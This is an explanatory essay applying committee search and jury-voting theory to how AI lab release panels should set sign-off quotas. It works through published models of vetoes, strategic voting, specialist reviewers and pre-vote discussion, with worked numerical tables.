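P·(W − z) is the sum of each row's chance times its gain, over the rows that meet the quota. Under unanimity only the top row counts, so the equation becomes (1 − d)z = d(1 − z)⁴/2. Under 2 of 3 the top two rows add up to (1 − z)²(1 − 2z²)/2, and under 1 of 3 all the rows add up to (1 − 2z + z⁴)/2.

### Why reviewers accept less than a lone decision maker

At a discount factor of 0.9, the CEO's standard was 0.63, but each member of a 2 of 3 panel has a standard of only 0.51. If the product lead turns down today's candidate, the other two may choose one next month that the product lead likes even less, or block one that the product lead loves. Both possibilities make waiting less valuable, so the product lead sets a lower standard now.

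Albrecht and colleagues prove that committee members set a lower standard than a lone searcher under every quota. A lone searcher could simulate a committee by drawing random votes for imaginary colleagues and following the result, and would do exactly as well as a real member. But the searcher could do better by ignoring the votes whenever the result was a poor candidate. A lone searcher therefore always has better prospects, and so sets a higher standard. The argument doesn't require members' values to be independent, and it fails only if the members always agree exactly.

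A reviewer may therefore approve a model that they would not release if the decision were theirs alone. For example, a safety lead may vote for a candidate worth 0.55 because the alternative is another month of bargaining with the same colleagues. A lab that wants to know what its reviewers think of a model should ask them separately from the vote.

Lower standards don't always mean a faster release. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a quota of 4 of 5, the standard is 0.37, against a lone searcher's 0.50, but the average wait is 2.6 candidates instead of two, because four people must like the same one. (The 2007 version of the committee paper gives a standard of 0.39, since its formula counts too many supporters. The 0.37 comes from the corrected weights in Luxen and Rachidi (2021), in *Committee Search Design*, who credit them to the published version.)

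More variety among candidates can also hurt a panel, though it always helps a lone searcher, who can reject the bad candidates and take a good one. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two members, a unanimity rule and a discount factor of 0.65. When the range of values widens from 1–3 to 0.5–3.5, with the same average, the panel's standard falls from 1.25 to 1.22, while a lone searcher's would rise from 1.32 to 1.38. The panel gains little from the best candidates because the other member will often veto them. So a lab whose reviewers all hold vetoes should expect less from bold training experiments than a lab with one decision maker.

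### The trade-off between quota and delay

Solving the equations for three discount factors gives the results below. The expected value V already allows for the cost of waiting.

| Discount factor | Quota | Release standard | Expected value to each member (V) | Chance of release per candidate | Average candidates until release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 89% | 1.1 |
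| 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 48% | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 18% | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 of 3 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 85% | 1.2 |
| 0.99 | 2 of 3 | 0.664 | 0.671 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 3 of 3 | 0.660 | 0.667 | 3.9% | 25 |
| 0.999 | 1 of 3 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 84% | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 2 of 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 21% | 4.7 |
| 0.999 | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.8% | 125 |

A CEO deciding alone would expect 0.70, 0.88 and 0.96 at the three discount factors, so sharing the decision gives a worse expected result whatever the quota. Justifying a panel therefore requires something this model leaves out, such as knowledge that the CEO lacks or a reason not to trust the CEO's priorities.

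At 0.9, moving from 2 of 3 to unanimity nearly triples the wait. The wait would quadruple if the reviewers kept their standard of 0.51, because all three would then approve only 12 per cent of candidates. Instead, each reviewer becomes more lenient, which a lab should expect when it adds a veto to be stricter. The released candidate is still better on average, at 0.72 per member against 0.63 under 2 of 3, but not by enough to make up for the delay.

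At 0.99, the two quotas are worth almost the same to the members, although one takes four months and the other about two years if candidates arrive monthly. Someone outside the panel might care a great deal about that difference. At 0.999, unanimity is clearly better for the members, but they wait more than ten years on average. The calculation assumes that the supply of candidates stays the same, which is implausible over such a long period.

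### When unanimity is best

In the table of gains, a candidate with two approvals out of three benefits the average member if 2/3 is greater than the release standard, z. Otherwise, the panel would do better to wait. With evenly spread values, any panel benefits on average from releasing a candidate if the share of reviewers who approve it exceeds z. For three reviewers, the best quota is 1 of 3 at discount factors below 27/41 (about 0.66), 2 of 3 between 27/41 and 108/109 (about 0.991), and unanimity above that. At a monthly discount factor of 0.991, a benefit delayed by a year keeps about 90 per cent of its value.

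Albrecht and colleagues prove a general version, in which the best quota never falls as members become more patient, and unanimity is best if they are patient enough. With a low quota, the committee may release a candidate that a member dislikes, which ends the search. A high quota makes it easier to veto a candidate that the member likes, but the search then continues, which does little harm if members are patient.

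The patience needed to make unanimity the best rule rises steeply as the panel grows. With n reviewers and evenly spread values, unanimity is best only if the discount factor d satisfies d/(1 − d) > 2(n − 1)nⁿ. At that threshold, it takes nⁿ candidates on average to find one that everyone approves. For two reviewers, the threshold is a discount factor of 0.89, and the search takes four candidates on average. For five reviewers, the threshold is 0.99996, and the search takes 3,125 candidates, or 260 years of monthly releases. A panel of five should require three sign-offs at a discount factor of 0.9 and four at 0.99.

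Adding reviewers can hurt even if the required share of sign-offs stays the same. At a discount factor of 0.9, requiring 4 of 6 sign-offs instead of 2 of 3 lowers the expected value from 0.57 to 0.52. Albrecht and colleagues find the opposite for very impatient panels, but that would apply only if a lab lost most of a model's value every month.

For large panels, *On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) seems to contradict the case for unanimity. In its model, a candidate's value to a member is x + θ, where x is the same for everyone and θ is personal and averages zero. In a very large panel, the personal parts average out, so the share of approvals depends almost entirely on x. If members are also patient, the best quota is the share of members for whom θ is positive, which is one half if θ is distributed symmetrically.

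In their example, x is uniformly distributed from −1 to 3 and θ from −1 to 1. A simple majority rule gives each member 3, the highest possible common value. Requiring three quarters of members to approve gives 2.5 and requiring unanimity gives 2, because the panel must wait so long for a candidate that satisfies its least enthusiastic members. Requiring only one quarter also gives 2.5, because members accept mediocre candidates for fear that others will soon approve something worse for them.

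The two results are consistent because Compte and Jehiel first let the panel grow without limit and then make its members patient, whereas Albrecht and colleagues fix the panel's size. A release panel of three to seven people is small, but few labs are patient enough for unanimity among five reviewers. In this model, the practical choice is usually a majority or one vote more than a majority.

### Candidates that differ in one way or in many

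Reviewers may disagree about only one thing, such as how readily a model should refuse risky requests. Suppose successive checkpoints differ only in this respect, and five reviewers each prefer a different level of refusal. According to *Bargaining and Majority Rules* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010), at most two members then determine the outcome, whatever the quota. If all five must sign off, these would be the strictest and the most permissive reviewers, since a checkpoint that both accept will also suit everyone between them. Adding a sixth reviewer whose preference falls between theirs would not change the outcome, even if that reviewer must also sign off. If only three of the five must sign off, the middle reviewer would determine the outcome.

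Candidates can differ in at least three ways, which are misuse risk, alignment and product quality. When they differ in many ways, every panel member influences the result. The panel will also accept a much wider range of candidates, unless it requires unanimity, so which one it releases depends more on luck. A lab that wants predictable releases therefore has some reason to require a high number of sign-offs, even if that causes delays.

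The best quota also depends on whether one reviewer's gain is another's loss. Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers*, consider proposals that have the same total value but divide it differently. Holding out cannot raise the total, so requiring unanimity only causes delay. With four members and a discount factor of 0.9999, this delay wastes about 10 per cent of the total. Any smaller quota nearly eliminates the loss.

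A two-person version shows how this could happen in a lab. Suppose a candidate worth x to the product lead is always worth 1 − x to the misuse lead, because customers and attackers want the same abilities. If one approval is enough, the panel releases the first candidate and each lead expects a value of 0.50. If both must approve, they wait for a compromise, which takes 3.5 candidates on average at a discount factor of 0.9, and each expects 0.40. But this calculation counts only the value to the two leads. If the misuse lead's objection concerns thousands of possible victims, the panel's average value is the wrong thing to maximise, and the comparison does not measure how safe it is to release the first candidate.

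All of these results assume that the panel can only accept or reject each candidate. In *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, Compte and Jehiel compare this with a panel that can also bargain over how to divide the benefits of each proposal. If bargaining is possible, unanimity is the best rule for a large panel of patient members. When the total benefit is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, unanimity secures nearly the maximum, while simple majority secures two thirds of it. Simple majority secures less because a proposer needs to satisfy only half the members and can do so with a small total, whereas unanimity makes the panel wait for a total large enough to give everyone a share.

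A release panel is somewhere between the two models, because reviewers cannot divide a checkpoint but can change the terms of its release. If the misuse lead objects to one capability, the lab can restrict that capability to customers whose identity it has checked, and the product lead may still prefer that to waiting. The more freely reviewers can adjust the terms, the less harm a veto does. A lab that gives each reviewer a veto should also let reviewers propose conditions under which they would approve the release.

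Larger labs may have teams instead of single leads. *Group decision making* (Compte and Jehiel, 2011), a very preliminary paper, compares one vote among all members with separate votes inside each group, where every group has a veto. With three equal groups and one overall vote, a quota below two thirds lets two groups impose a candidate on the third. A higher quota causes delay unless most members of some group tend to do better than that group's average. Separate votes can avoid both problems if each group's internal quota is slightly below the share of its members who typically do better than its average. In a symmetric group, that quota is just under half.

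However, someone must keep the internal quotas low. If the groups set their own, each is tempted to raise its quota, because a group that is harder to satisfy gets candidates it likes better. Everyone then waits longer. Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain reports. The theory concerns large groups and these bodies are small, but the temptation is the same, which is another reason for a lab to state in its policy what majority each body needs for approval.

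### Specialists with vetoes

The analysis so far assumes that each reviewer knows everything that matters to him or her, but in practice the misuse lead may understand the biology tests and have only a vague idea of what the alignment tests show. *Search Committees* (Moldovanu and Shi, 2010) models two specialists who each have a veto. A candidate has two independent qualities, and each specialist observes only one. Each cares about both qualities but puts a weight *a* of at least one half on his or her own specialty. Moldovanu and Shi call a high *a* partisanship. Instead of using a discount factor, the model subtracts a fixed amount from each specialist's payoff for every further candidate.

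A specialist now learns from the other's approval that the quality he or she can't see is above the other's standard. If qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each candidate has a cost of c, each specialist's standard is 1 − (2c/a)^(1/3). A cost of 0.01 gives the following results.

| Weight on own specialty | Standard for own specialty | Average candidates until release | Value to each specialist |
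|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 8.5 | 0.744 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 11.2 | 0.739 |
| 1.00 | 0.73 | 13.6 | 0.729 |

Partisan specialists set higher standards, take longer and end up slightly worse off. Putting more weight on what they control raises their standards in the same way as minding delay less would, because it makes delay matter less by comparison. Moldovanu and Shi show that, for a wide class of distributions, partisanship can at most double the search time. In this example, the reviewers lose very little, so they may not notice that they have become too demanding, although the users who wait another five months might.

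A lab should worry more about a panel with only one partisan member. Suppose both specialists put a weight of 0.6 on their own subject, so both have a standard of 0.68. If the misuse lead's weight rises to 0.9, perhaps after an embarrassing incident, the misuse lead's standard rises to 0.75 and the alignment lead's falls to 0.63. The alignment lead accepts more candidates because they expect a longer wait for the next one the misuse lead will accept. Moldovanu and Shi prove that, under the same condition on the distribution, the second standard always falls in such a case. A lab that urges one safety team to be tougher may therefore weaken the check in another area. Agreeing on a fixed minimum for each area before the candidates arrive would prevent this.

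Specialists also choose different models from generalists who can judge both qualities. At a weight of 0.75 and a cost of 0.01, generalists require a weighted average of at least 0.74, while specialists require at least 0.70 in each area. The specialists reject a candidate with qualities of 1.00 and 0.68, although both generalists would accept it. They accept one with 0.71 and 0.72, which the generalists would reject. If a low score in one area means danger, the specialists' choices look better than this mathematical model suggests, because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in the other.

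Generalists do better than specialists if reviewing a candidate takes them no more effort, since they know more. If judging both qualities takes a generalist twice as much effort as judging one, specialists do better when the qualities are evenly distributed. For the other distributions that Moldovanu and Shi consider, specialists do better if it takes four times as much. Reviewers who have to master biology, cybersecurity and alignment may well face increases of this size.

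Sharing power can benefit the person who gives it up. With a weight of 0.5 and a search cost of 0.01, a specialist deciding alone would review five candidates on average and expect a value of 0.65. Giving the other specialist a veto lengthens the search but raises the expected value to 0.74. With a weight of 0.75, the veto helps only if the search cost is lower. Similarly, a CEO who understands the product but not the safety tests has a selfish reason to give a veto to someone who understands the tests, as long as their priorities are similar enough.

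### Reviewing several candidates at once

A lab can also let several checkpoints accumulate and have the panel choose among them. Luxen and Rachidi study panels that see K candidates each period. Each member votes for one candidate or for none, and a candidate needs at least q votes to be chosen, where q is more than half the panel. Each member's best strategy is to vote for their favourite if it exceeds their standard.

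Whether it helps to review candidates in batches depends on how many sign-offs are required. If approval must be unanimous, reviewing one candidate at a time is better unless a batch lowers the review cost per candidate. If fewer sign-offs are required, larger batches are better regardless of the pattern of costs, as long as costs are low enough. When costs are very low, a unanimous panel already holds out for nearly perfect candidates, so batches can improve its choice very little. A majority panel never becomes that selective because its members fear being outvoted, and a batch improves the panel's choice by making each member vote for a favourite.

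Reviewing candidates in batches brings modest gains in the running example. With a quota of 2 of 3 and negligible costs, reviewing candidates one at a time is worth 0.71 to each member, two at a time 0.72 and five at a time 0.75. If candidates arrive monthly, waiting for five delays the panel's first vote by four months, which reduces the value by 34 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9. Batches make more sense if the lab can produce several versions at once, for instance by giving copies of one checkpoint different final training, and can run the same tests on all of them.

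Reviewers may want to approve more than one candidate in a batch. Luxen and Rachidi explain that a reviewer who likes two candidates about equally might approve both, but one with a clear favourite might withhold approval from an acceptable second choice to help the favourite win. A lab that compares several candidates should therefore decide beforehand whether reviewers may approve more than one, and expect some tactical voting if they may.

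### Where the assumptions fail

The choice of quota depends most on the assumption that reviewers' values are independent. But real reviewers see the same tests, and a model that deceives its users will alarm all of them. Suppose all three reviewers agree on the value of half the candidates, and their values for the other half are independent as before. At a discount factor of 0.9, the expected value is then 0.63 under a 2-of-3 rule and 0.61 under unanimity, so the gap shrinks from 0.08 to 0.02. The wait under unanimity falls from 5.7 candidates to 3.7. Unanimity becomes the best rule at a discount factor of about 0.956, down from 0.991.

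Vetoes do less harm when reviewers tend to agree, because a candidate that satisfies one reviewer often satisfies all. They do more harm when reviewers' priorities are opposed, as with the product lead and the misuse lead, whose values always added up to 1. Before choosing a quota, a lab should check how often its reviewers' ratings of past candidates agreed. This is easy to record and would be more useful than a precise estimate of the discount factor.

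Successive candidates also tend to draw the same objections. If the misuse lead objects to an ability in this month's checkpoint, next month's will probably have it too. If each new candidate has a 50 per cent chance of getting the same votes as the last, and reviewers don't change their standards, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the average wait rises from 2.1 candidates to 3.1 under 2 of 3, and from 5.7 to 10.4 under unanimity. A high quota therefore carries a greater risk of deadlock than in the basic model, unless the lab changes the AI model in response to the objection.

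Values between 0 and 1 also imply that no candidate is worse for any reviewer than never releasing anything, so a safety review would have no harmful release to prevent. If values run from −1 to 1, the expected values at a discount factor of 0.9 become 0.08 for 1 of 3, 0.29 for 2 of 3 and 0.24 for unanimity. Requiring only one sign-off is then barely better than never releasing, and unanimity becomes the best rule once the discount factor reaches about 0.964. A small chance of an extremely bad release would further strengthen the case for a high quota.

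Reviewers may also differ in patience. The product lead may have quarterly targets, while the alignment lead would happily wait a year. Under unanimity, more patient members get outcomes closer to what they want, and Compte and Jehiel show that a member who becomes almost perfectly patient gets nearly everything they want. A veto therefore gives more power to a reviewer who doesn't mind waiting. This might suit a lab that wants to favor caution, but a reviewer whose bonus depends on a launch date has a much weaker veto than the written rule suggests.

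The model also assumes that reviewers already know what a candidate is worth to them, but in practice they have to find out. In *The Optimality of Majority Rule*, Bobkova models voters who choose between learning about an option's objective quality and how well it suits them personally. The further the quota is from a simple majority, the less they learn about quality. Under unanimity, the misuse lead might study only what affects the misuse team and miss signs that the checkpoint is generally unreliable. Bobkova's voters decide once and don't search, so the result may not fully carry over. Still, a lab that requires unanimity could guard against this problem by assigning someone to examine overall quality.

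Finally, reviewers in the model judge each candidate afresh and never trade favours. Albrecht and colleagues note that many patterns of voting become possible once a committee can return to rejected candidates, as a lab can, and votes can depend on everything that has happened. For example, the product lead could accept a delay in March in return for the misuse lead's support in June. Such deals may shorten a search, but the sign-off in June may then reflect the deal more than the misuse lead's judgement of the checkpoint.

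## Choose the number of sign-offs when reviewers judge the same safety question

So far the reviewers have disagreed because they wanted different things from a model, but reviewers can also want the same thing and disagree about the facts. Suppose everyone on a panel wants to release a candidate if it is safe and refuse it if it isn't. Nobody knows for certain whether it is safe, so each reviewer votes based on separate evidence. When the votes differ, some reviewers are wrong, and the quota determines whether the panel more often releases unsafe candidates or refuses safe ones.

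The French mathematician Condorcet studied this problem in 1785. If equally skilled voters are each right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. When each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 90 per cent of the time, a majority of five 94 per cent and a majority of eleven 99 per cent. But Condorcet's result counts both kinds of mistake equally, and releasing an unsafe model is rarely exactly as bad as holding back a safe one.

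### From votes to odds

Suppose the panel has five reviewers, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the candidate is safe. Experience suggests that 80 per cent of candidates are safe, so the odds before anyone votes are 4 to 1 in favour of safety. Each reviewer approves a safe candidate four times as often as an unsafe one. An approval therefore multiplies the odds by four and a refusal divides them by four, so one refusal cancels one approval.

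| Approvals out of five | Odds that the candidate is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 to 1 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 to 16 | 94% |
| 0 | 1 to 256 | 99.6% |

Let C be the loss from a false release and B the loss from a false rejection, each compared with the correct decision. The panel should release the candidate if the odds of safety are at least C/B. If C is 20 times B, three approvals are not quite enough, so the panel should require four. If C is 1,000 times B, it should require all five. If C is 5,000 times B, even five approvals would not justify a release.

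### The quota formula

The same reasoning works for any panel of equally accurate reviewers. If s is the chance that a candidate is safe before the vote and p is each reviewer's accuracy, the odds after k approvals from n reviewers are s/(1 − s) × [p/(1 − p)]^(2k − n). Setting these odds equal to C/B and taking logarithms gives the best quota q. It is the smallest whole number at or above

n/2 + ln[(1 − s)C/(sB)] / (2 ln[p/(1 − p)])

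In the example, the formula gives 3.08 for a cost ratio of 20 and 4.49 for a ratio of 1,000, which round up to four and five sign-offs. If the result is greater than n, the panel should never release anything on this evidence. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, derived an equivalent formula for a decision maker who consults a group of experts. They also noted that when the prior odds and the costs outweigh anything the experts could report, there is no point in asking them. A lab in that position needs better tests or more reviewers before it votes.

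The next table gives the share of mistakes under each quota and the expected cost per candidate, measured in units of B.

| Quota | Unsafe candidates released | Safe candidates refused | Cost if C/B is 20 | Cost if C/B is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.28 | 11.6 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% | 0.24 | 1.6 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 0.54 | 0.60 |

A lab doesn't need a precise estimate of the costs, because the formula uses the logarithm of their ratio. In this example, a lab needs four approvals for any ratio above 16 and up to 256. A lab that cannot tell whether its ratio is closer to 20 or 1,000 should lean towards the higher quota. Requiring five approvals when four are enough roughly doubles the expected cost, but requiring three when the lab needs five multiplies it by 19.

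The number of sign-offs needed also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they are right only 60 per cent of the time, a cost ratio of 20 is enough to require all five approvals. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, four approvals are enough even at a ratio of 1,000.

The formula also shows that the rule should specify how far approvals must outnumber refusals, rather than a fixed share of approvals such as two thirds. At a cost ratio of 20, approvals must outnumber refusals by at least two, which means 3 of 4, 4 of 6 or 7 of 12, so the required share falls from 75 to 58 per cent as the panel grows. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found the same pattern for committees that approve or reject investment projects. When the members are equally likely to make either mistake, the best quota rises by about one for every two people who join, and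 it gets closer to a simple majority as the committee grows.

Sah and Stiglitz also compare committees with hierarchies, in which a project reaches the next level only if the one below has approved it. A hierarchy of five levels accepts the same projects as a committee of five that requires unanimity, provided each person judges in the same way, but reviewing stops at the first refusal. In our example, that would reduce the average number of reviews per candidate from five to 2.9.

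### Reviewers who make one mistake more than the other

Reviewers are unlikely to be equally good at recognising safe and unsafe models. For instance, if a test fails to reveal a dangerous ability, everyone who relies on it will be too lenient. Suppose each reviewer approves 95 per cent of safe candidates but also 40 per cent of unsafe ones. An approval now multiplies the odds of safety by only 2.4, while a refusal divides them by 12. With four approvals and one refusal, the odds of safety are about 11 to 1, so a lab that considers releasing an unsafe model 20 times as bad as rejecting a safe one should require all five approvals.

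Now suppose the reviewers are too cautious and approve 60 per cent of safe candidates and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. An approval multiplies the odds that the candidate is safe by 12, and a refusal divides them by 2.4. Two approvals and three refusals leave odds of 43 to 1, so the lab should release the candidate even though most of the panel refused. This would be hard to defend in public, but a refusal is weak evidence when reviewers refuse nearly everything. Before choosing a quota, a lab should find out how its reviewers voted on past models that later proved safe or unsafe.

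Reviewers may also differ in skill. Nitzan and Paroush found that the best rule then gives each vote a weight of ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the reviewer's probability of being right. If both mistakes are equally bad and the prior odds are even, one reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time should outvote four who are each right 65 per cent of the time, even if all four agree. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the earlier results to reviewers whose accuracy depends on whether the candidate is safe. Each reviewer's weight then combines their accuracy on safe candidates with their accuracy on unsafe ones.

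Few labs would want to announce that their alignment lead's vote counts 4.8 times as much as a colleague's, and fewer could justify the number. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) mentions a practical reason for equal votes: organisations often choose the rule before they know who will sit on the committee. A lab can get some of the benefit of weighting by keeping people who know little about the question off the panel.

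The most doubtful assumption is still that reviewers judge independently. If all five rely on the same flawed test, no required number of sign-offs can make up for the flaw.

### A wrong refusal costs less when another candidate is coming

If a lab has only one release decision to make, it loses the whole benefit of a safe model by falsely rejecting it. If another candidate arrives next month, the lab loses only the difference in benefit between releasing now and waiting. B is then much smaller, so the best quota is higher.

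Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 1 and releasing an unsafe one is worth −10, compared with never releasing anything. If waiting is worth z, then refusing a safe candidate loses 1 − z and releasing an unsafe one loses 10 + z. The value of waiting depends on how well the panel will judge later candidates, so we have to find z and the quota together. Let a be the share of safe candidates that reach the quota, f the share of unsafe ones that do, and P = sa + (1 − s)f the chance that the panel releases any given candidate. A new candidate then has expected value V = sa − 10(1 − s)f + (1 − P)z, with z = dV as before. For our panel of five, we solve for V at each quota and choose the quota with the highest V, which gives the following results.

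| Situation | Value of waiting (z) | Cost of a false rejection | Cost of a false release | Ratio | Best quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later candidate | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 10.8 | 60 | 4 of 5 |
| Discount factor 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 11.0 | 276 | 5 of 5 |

The harm from an unsafe release is almost the same in every row. The quota rises because the harm from refusing a safe candidate becomes small. The panel reviews an average of 1.7 candidates before it releases one when the quota is 4 of 5, and 3.8 when it is 5 of 5.

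Unanimity is much easier to justify when reviewers share a goal than when they have independent priorities. With five reviewers who share a goal, unanimity becomes the best rule at a discount factor of about 0.989, compared with 0.99996 for five with independent priorities. At 0.99, unanimity has a value of 0.970 and requiring four of five sign-offs has a value of 0.968, so a lab with other reasons to avoid giving every reviewer a veto would lose very little by requiring four.

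If the default outcome is no release, a deadline reverses the effect for the last candidate. Waiting is then worth nothing, so the ratio returns to 10 and the best quota to three. If one more candidate is due before the deadline and the discount factor is 0.9, the ratio is about 25 and the panel should still require four. In this example, a lower quota is justified only for the final vote, and lowering it earlier reduces protection for little benefit.

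These figures assume that every candidate has the same 80 per cent chance of being safe. If the next candidate is likely to have the same fault as the last, waiting for it is worth less than the table indicates.

### Why a veto can make an approval mean less

Everything so far assumes that reviewers vote honestly, approving a candidate if their own evidence is favourable and refusing it otherwise. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that jurors who must reach a unanimous verdict have a reason not to vote this way. The same argument applies to a release panel, with approval in place of a vote to convict.

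A vote is pivotal if it changes the outcome, given how the others voted. Under 5 of 5, a reviewer's vote is pivotal only if the other four approve. Suppose the panel has a single decision to make, with a cost ratio of 20, and one reviewer has found evidence that the candidate is unsafe. If any of the other four refuses, the panel will refuse the candidate whatever this reviewer does. If all four approve, and have voted honestly, then four reviewers have evidence that the candidate is safe and one has evidence that it is unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 256 to 1. Approval requires only 20 to 1, so the reviewer should approve the candidate despite having evidence against it.

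But if everybody approved regardless of the evidence, four approvals would mean nothing, and the reviewer should refuse after all. The stable outcome, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by changing strategy alone, is between the two. Say that reviewers with unfavourable evidence approve with probability m. Each reviewer then approves a safe candidate with probability 0.8 + 0.2m and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 + 0.8m. A reviewer's own unfavourable evidence cancels the prior odds of 4 to 1, so the reviewer is indifferent when

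[(0.8 + 0.2m)/(0.2 + 0.8m)]⁴ = 20

The solution is m = 0.25, so a reviewer who finds a danger ignores it a quarter of the time. The panel then releases 1.1 per cent of unsafe candidates and refuses 55 per cent of safe ones. When only 4 of 5 sign-offs are required and reviewers vote honestly, the figures are 0.7 per cent and 26 per cent. Requiring a fifth sign-off to improve safety would therefore increase both kinds of mistake.

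Adding more people makes this worse. The table keeps the cost ratio at 20 and compares unanimity with the quota that the formula recommends.

| Reviewers | Unsafe released under unanimity | Safe refused under unanimity | Recommended quota | Unsafe released | Safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% | 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 55% | 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 12 | 1.5% | 60% | 7 of 12 | 0.4% | 1.9% |

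This matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general finding that, under a unanimity rule, a larger jury may convict more innocent people. In our example, the two error rates approach 1.8 and 63 per cent as the panel grows. In their model, if the rule instead required any fixed share of votes short of unanimity, both rates would approach zero.

The temptation to ignore evidence depends on the quota being too high. Under a 4-of-5 quota, a reviewer's vote decides the outcome when three colleagues approve and one refuses. A reviewer with unfavourable evidence then faces odds of 16 to 1, below the threshold of 20 to 1, and should refuse. Austen-Smith and Banks proved in 1996 that, for equally accurate voters, honest voting is rational exactly when the quota is the best one. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that, for voters of unequal skill, honest voting can be rational only under the best quota, and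 not always then. When the quota is wrong, at least one of the least accurate members can improve the result by voting against their own evidence.

So unanimity is still the right rule in some cases. At a cost ratio of 1,000, five approvals are necessary, and a reviewer with unfavourable evidence should refuse at odds of 256 to 1. The prospect of another candidate raises the ratio, so the problem is less likely for a lab that is willing to wait than for a jury. It is most serious when a lab requires unanimity for moderate-risk decisions, or keeps the unanimous rule for the last candidate before a deadline.

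Strategic voting also partly corrects a quota that is too strict. At a cost ratio of 20, requiring 5 of 5 sign-offs gives an expected cost of 0.54 with honest reviewers and 0.49 with strategic ones. Both are about twice the expected cost under the right quota.

Real reviewers may be less calculating than this. A reviewer who signs a release against their own findings might have to explain it later, and a mathematical argument about pivotal votes would be a poor excuse after an accident. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports that Feddersen went on to study how ethically minded voters would change such models.

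### Discussion before the vote

The reviewers in the example have to guess what their colleagues know. If they talked first, they would learn that the evidence was four to one in favour, calculate odds of 256 to 1, and all approve. With open discussion and a shared cost ratio, requiring 5 of 5 sign-offs releases the same candidates as requiring 4 of 5, so the quota matters little. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) shows that with limited communication of this kind, honest voting can be rational under general conditions, and that unanimity then performs better than any other rule.

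The drawback is that the written record now contains five approvals, although one reviewer found a problem. Someone who reads only the sign-offs would think the odds were 4,096 to 1. A lab should therefore keep each reviewer's findings from before the discussion as well as the final vote.

Discussion is less reliable if reviewers disagree about how bad a false release would be. Suppose the product lead thinks the cost ratio is 20, the misuse lead thinks it is 1,000, and the product lead has the only unfavourable evidence on the panel. If the product lead reports it, the misuse lead puts the odds at 256 to 1 and refuses. If the product lead claims to have found nothing wrong, the misuse lead puts the odds at 4,096 to 1 and approves. The product lead has a reason to lie because he or she considers 256 to 1 good enough.

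Coughlan proved that, in the standard model, sharing all evidence and then voting honestly cannot be an equilibrium when members might still disagree after sharing it. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, changed the model so that members' information can be more or less consistent. They found that members can then share everything honestly in many cases where they might still disagree.

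A safety review has another advantage over a jury because reviewers can attach test logs to their claims. The product lead in the example could still leave out an awkward result, but that would be hard if the misuse lead had access to the same test system. Agreeing on an approximate cost ratio before anyone sees the results would remove the reason to hide them. The reviewers don't need to agree on an exact ratio, because every ratio above 16 and up to 256 leads to the same vote on the same evidence.

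Feddersen himself doubts that a veto makes people talk more. Unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought", he told Chen.

### A second review after a split vote

Coughlan also considers mistrials. The original jury model treats every failure to convict as an acquittal, but many real juries must also be unanimous to acquit, and a split jury can lead to a new trial. A release panel could similarly release the candidate after five approvals, reject it after five refusals, and send it to a new panel with fresh evidence after any split.

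A reviewer's vote is now pivotal when the other four all approve or all refuse. Four approvals suggest that the candidate is safe, and four refusals suggest that it is dangerous. If repeat reviews cost nothing, these two effects cancel out exactly in our example, so each reviewer should vote as if deciding alone. With a cost ratio of 10, a reviewer with favourable evidence sees odds of 16 to 1 that the candidate is safe and approves, while one with unfavourable evidence sees even odds and refuses. Everyone votes honestly, and the final decision is wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

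Accuracy this high takes three panels on average, or about 15 separate reviews. Each panel also needs new evidence, so asking the same people to reread the same reports wouldn't work. Still, the example suggests that a lab that requires unanimity should not automatically treat a split vote as a rejection. A split vote seems like a good reason for further evaluation, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can already request.

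### The jury experiment

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote against their own evidence. They gave each member of a jury-like group private information that pointed towards guilt or innocence. The groups had three or six members, needed a majority or a unanimous vote to convict, and voted with or without deliberating first.

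Suppose each member of such a group has information that is right 70 per cent of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both mistakes are equally bad. Under unanimity, the theory predicts that a member whose information points to innocence will vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in a group of three and 65 per cent of the time in a group of six. Under majority rule in a group of three, it predicts that the same member will always vote to acquit.

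Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their information pointed to innocence. Guarnaschelli and colleagues consider this roughly consistent with the theory. The groups' decisions fit the theory less well, because wrong convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule.

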